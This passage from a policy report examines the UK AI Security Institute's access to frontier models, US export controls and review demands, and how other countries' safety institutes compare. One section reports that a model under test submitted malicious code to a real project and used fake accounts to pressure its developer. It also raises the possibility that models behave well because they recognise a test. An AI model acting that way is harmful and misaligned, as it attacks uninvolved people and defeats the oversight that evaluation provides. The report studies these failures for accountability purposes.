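TIME wrote that AISI could look like "a taxpayer-funded helper" to companies that release potentially dangerous systems whenever they choose. People inside AISI reply that a government without its own experts would have no say. Both points can be true. Irving admitted that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". Because AISI needs access to future models, it has a reason to go easy on current ones. Its published results often describe broken safeguards, so they don't seem lenient, but outsiders cannot see what it leaves out.

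AISI often withholds its results, which Ilott and Leung defended by saying that the results contain sensitive material. That is a strong argument for withholding a method of extracting instructions for making a weapon, but a much weaker one for withholding whether a company fixed a fault, since AISI could disclose this once the fix was in place.

Khlaaf (2025), who had worked with the Taskforce and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the turn towards security. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear AI systems for military use too early, and wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. AISI's usual response to the first concern is that it never endorses any model as safe. It has a weaker answer to the second. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using Claude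 models in public services. A different unit negotiated that deal, but the government was now a prospective customer of a company whose products it tested.

### When Washington cut off access

These objections all concern AISI's relationship with the companies. In 2026 the more serious threat to its access came from the American government.

In June President Trump placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Britain lost access for three weeks and that the controls cut off AISI too. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a separate Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. News reporting therefore supports the block itself, but the claim about AISI rests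 on Coleman and Lawrence, who were arguing that Britain should gain leverage over access to AI.

The next interruption affected AISI's core work of testing models before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without giving the model to AISI. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). METR, the American non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, did test it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, which an official explained was "because they're American companies."

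The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI waited longer for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic shared the model only after the reversal, AISI lacked access for about 40 days after launch, so it could not test the model before deployment.

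British legislation would only partly solve this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company facing conflicting orders from London and Washington would probably obey Washington and leave the British market until the dispute ended. The voluntary arrangement has always needed the companies' consent, and since 2026 it has evidently needed the White House's as well.

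### The testing incident of July 2026

AISI has also made a serious mistake. In July 2026 it tested Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. AISI described the episode in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said no harm had resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when researchers told it that the target was a real, uninvolved person.

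The model's conduct reflected badly on Anthropic, but the open connection was AISI's responsibility. An institute that looks for dangerous behaviour should expect to find it and contain its tests accordingly. AISI deserves credit for investigating the failure and publishing the results within about three months.

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often realised they were in a test. If models behave well because they recognise a test, AISI can learn little from good results about how they will behave in use, and more testing of the same kind won't help.

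### Is it still a start-up?

AISI has kept much of the Taskforce's pace, as the quick publication on Mythos Preview suggests, and some of its people. Hogarth is still chair, and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, has been there since the beginning.

Most of the other early leaders have moved on. Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce of 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, before de Zoete took over. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving has also left, and Summerfield now directs research with Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind. So AISI still attracts senior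 researchers and no longer depends on the group that built it.

The narrow mission has lasted less well. The unit began by testing models, but it now also funds outside research, advises on diplomacy and drafts international standards, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to support a British industry of private AI testers too. They also warn it against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder, though AISI is already distributing more than £15 million in grants.

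## What did other governments copy, and what did they leave out?

By 2026 more than a dozen governments had founded an AI safety institute or joined the international network of them. The New York Times called the British institute a blueprint for other countries. Any public body that studies the risks of AI can call itself an AI safety institute, so the name is weak evidence of copying. Governments can also copy or omit other parts of AISI's design: its own technical staff, a secure budget, some freedom from the usual hiring rules, the prime minister's backing, and voluntary agreements for companies to share models before release.

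| | Britain: AISI | United States: CAISI | EU: AI Office | Australia: AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Test frontier AI and advise government | Test frontier AI and promote American standards | Enforce the EU's AI Act | Monitor and test AI, and share findings |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | 20 to 25 in all (2024) | No head of AI safety after three months (2024) | Recruiting from late 2025 |
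| Money | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | A$29.9 million |
| Hiring | Advance approval for batches of exceptional appointments | Some staff on loan from universities | EU staff rules | Public advertisements |
| Backing | Prime minister, from the start | Vice-president at the launch, White House managers since 2026 | Legislation | Industry minister |
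| Testing before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal powers | Unclear |

### The United States

Britain had already announced its institute when Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American one at the Bletchley summit, according to Rob Reich's *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The timing suggests that the US took the idea of an institute from Britain, but the American institute's main job, designing and running tests of new models before release, built on access that President Biden's officials had negotiated earlier in 2023. Paul Christiano, who had sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, joined the US institute in April 2024 and led its technical work.

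Reich was not present at the talks with the companies but doubted that they had been difficult, because the arrangement suited both sides. A company could point to an outside check, which might also help protect it from liability after a disaster. If he is right, voluntary testing is the easiest part of the British model to copy.

Money was much harder to find. The administration put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, but Congress never authorised or funded it. Reich said it had to run on "couch change" left in the department's budget. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the think tank CFG, lists its funding for 2024/25 as $10 million, through NIST. Both accounts could be right if NIST found the money within its existing budget. In summer 2024 the institute had 20 to 25 staff in total,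 while AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers.

American law allows universities and foundations to pay for people who work as full-time federal employees, and Stanford lent Reich to the institute during his sabbatical. He joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. The Taskforce also borrowed staff, but they added to a team it was paying for. A body that relies on borrowed staff can take only people whom someone else will fund, and can keep them only as long as they can be spared. Reich left after about ten months, partly because he wanted the rest of his sabbatical for his own projects.

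In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, Reich hoped that the institute's narrow focus on national security would protect it, because any president would want to know whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Most staff hired under Biden still worked there. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to hey.paris, a commentator's blog, its new mission included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

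The blog says that the American institute "collapsed" because it existed only at the president's discretion, and that Australia should establish its own institute in law. "Collapsed" is too strong, because CAISI still tests models. The legal explanation is also incomplete, since AISI has no statute either and has kept its staff and budget under three prime ministers from two parties. Unlike the American body, AISI had a government that wanted to keep it roughly as it was.

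CAISI's leadership has since been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the same report.

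Some members of Congress want to give CAISI more support. On 25 June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The bill would also establish CAISI in law, a status AISI still lacks. But a committee vote is an early step, and authorising money only permits Congress to spend it.

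### After the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry out the accord. Its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own regulatory body, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

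Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's new role is not yet clear. It has a part in the administration's system for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But that system is voluntary, and the White House finalised its rules in August without releasing them, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. The audits under the accord could make CAISI less important if private auditors do most of the checking, or more important if someone has to check the auditors. In November, ABC News reported that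 the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

CAISI has meanwhile moved closer to the president. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage it jointly. According to Reuters, the administration was planning in October to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

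CAISI's critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Closeness to the head of government can't be their main worry, because AISI had made a similar move in July, when Burnham brought it into his own office. Others think the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had already stopped publishing its research by August, when members of Congress began asking why. AISI also withholds a good deal, but it published a warning to the prime minister four months after its move. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the critics are right.

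### The EU chose a regulator

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority that AISI lacks. It enforces the AI Act and evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk". But the Commission designed the office around the Act and only later gave it the duties of a safety institute, when governments agreed to form the network. CFG concluded that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute".

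The EU AI Office was slow to recruit at first. In about September 2024, more than 104 days after its launch, it still had no head of its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. CFG compared this with the US institute, which took 74 days to hire Christiano, and the Taskforce, which took 81 days to publish its first report and name its research leads. The comparison covers only the first few months, and it is a little unfair because the office also had a large law to put into effect. The office also had to recruit under the EU's common staff rules, though the Taskforce had civil service rules to follow too.

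CFG came close to proposing the British model for Europe. It praised AISI's speed and flexibility as an example and suggested that the AI Office concentrate on enforcement, leaving risk assessment to a new institution. This would be a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. The plan would separate testing from regulation, as Britain does, but it would use a large shared laboratory instead of a small team in a ministry.

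A government can rely on trust or legal powers to get information from AI companies. A company may speak more freely to a tester that cannot punish it, and CFG warned that the AI Office could find it hard to build trust while enforcing the law. But a regulator needs trust less, because it can require companies to cooperate. Some AI companies told CFG that they had worked with AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first. The EU would therefore need good testers either way, since a regulator with legal access to a model still has to know what to look for.

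### Australia and the smaller institutes

Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding and plans to start in early 2026. Its job advertisements covered nearly the same risks that the UK's AISI works on. According to hey.paris, these were chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control and influence on public opinion.

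There is some direct evidence of British influence. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. In May 2026, after the Australian institute had opened, Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told the New York Times that AISI had become a template for other countries. The article in The Star does not give the month of Leung's visit. The visit may have come before Ayres's announcement and helped to prompt it, or it may have come later and influenced only how officials built the institute. Shen helped to organise the visit, so she has a reason to think it mattered.

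Australia has no frontier developer and imports the models it uses, so it can't easily copy what AISI does with its staff. According to the blog, Australia's institute is unlikely to see many of these models before release. The blog suggests that the institute specialise, for example in how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and Australian rules. That would be cheaper than a smaller version of AISI and harder for another country to do.

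The evidence of borrowing is thinner elsewhere. Most of the details below come from CFG and date from 2024.

- Canada's institute had C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. This was modest but more secure than the American funding.
- Japan set up a new body in February 2024, three months after Bletchley, inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. The date fits British influence but doesn't prove it.
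- Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which opened in June 2022 with S$50 million (about $37 million), almost a year before the Taskforce existed. It had already tested a frontier model by 2024, so an older institution need not be a slow one.
- France divided the work between two established bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. Researchers there already had jobs and equipment, so France had less need of a start-up.
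- India appears in the New York Times's list of countries with similar institutes, but the list is evidence only of a similar purpose.

Several of these governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate, and ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. Australia was a founding member a year before it announced an institute, so membership is weak evidence of what a government has built. Reich, who helped with the launch, says the network could have been limited to democracies, which would have excluded China, or based on open science and open to any government that wanted to take part. China was not a founding member. According to CEPA, it has since set up its own institute, as have Germany, Brazil and Israel.

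The network has since removed "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if each government develops its own standards. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, should reduce this problem a little. Other national institutes' use of Inspect is also better evidence that they copied the UK than any of the names are.

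### Britain's second AI taskforce

Britain has also reused the idea. Burnham launched the AI Taskforce in July 2026 to transform public services, promote growth and direct the government's AI strategy. It has in effect taken over the two jobs that the Frontier AI Taskforce dropped in 2023, while AISI continues the testing.

The chair, Lord Vallance, is much more of an insider than Hogarth was. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then a science minister, and also chairs a plan to develop the Oxford-Cambridge corridor. Ilott, who runs the unit, is the most direct link to the 2023 Taskforce.

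The reporting lines are more complicated than those of the 2023 unit. Hogarth answered to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Vallance reports directly to Burnham, but the unit reports to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who is also supposed to "lead" it. The UK government says the Vaccine Taskforce showed the value of "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". With a minister leading, a chair advising and an official managing, it is unclear whom Burnham would hold responsible if the unit failed. The launch announcement also gave no budget and no powers over other departments, whereas the 2023 unit had £100 million from the start.

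Coleman and Lawrence, a university public affairs manager and a former Treasury adviser, argue that the new unit needs both. They want it to secure guaranteed long-term British access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament, partly by offering American companies good terms for building data centres in Britain. Much of that depends on other ministries. They cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mainly because a grid connection takes ten months longer. They therefore want the Taskforce to be able to direct the energy and housing ministries and put important projects on existing fast tracks for approval. They also want it to have a protected budget, quick ministerial decisions and permission to make some bets that fail.

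Their case for powers is stronger than it would have been in 2023, because Hogarth's team could test a model without the energy ministry's help, but a unit that wants data centres built cannot connect them to the grid itself. The case for a protected budget is simpler, since a unit that has to ask other departments for money will probably adopt their priorities.

Their goal is harder to defend. The Vaccine Taskforce could measure its progress in doses, but a guarantee of access depends on the willingness to honour it. The export controls of June 2026 overrode any promises Anthropic had made to its British users. Coleman and Lawrence reply that companies with capital in Britain would have reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. That lobbying might shorten the next interruption, but it couldn't rule one out. Powers of direction also create an accountability problem, because if the Taskforce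 ordered a grid decision that went wrong, the energy secretary would still have to defend it in Parliament.
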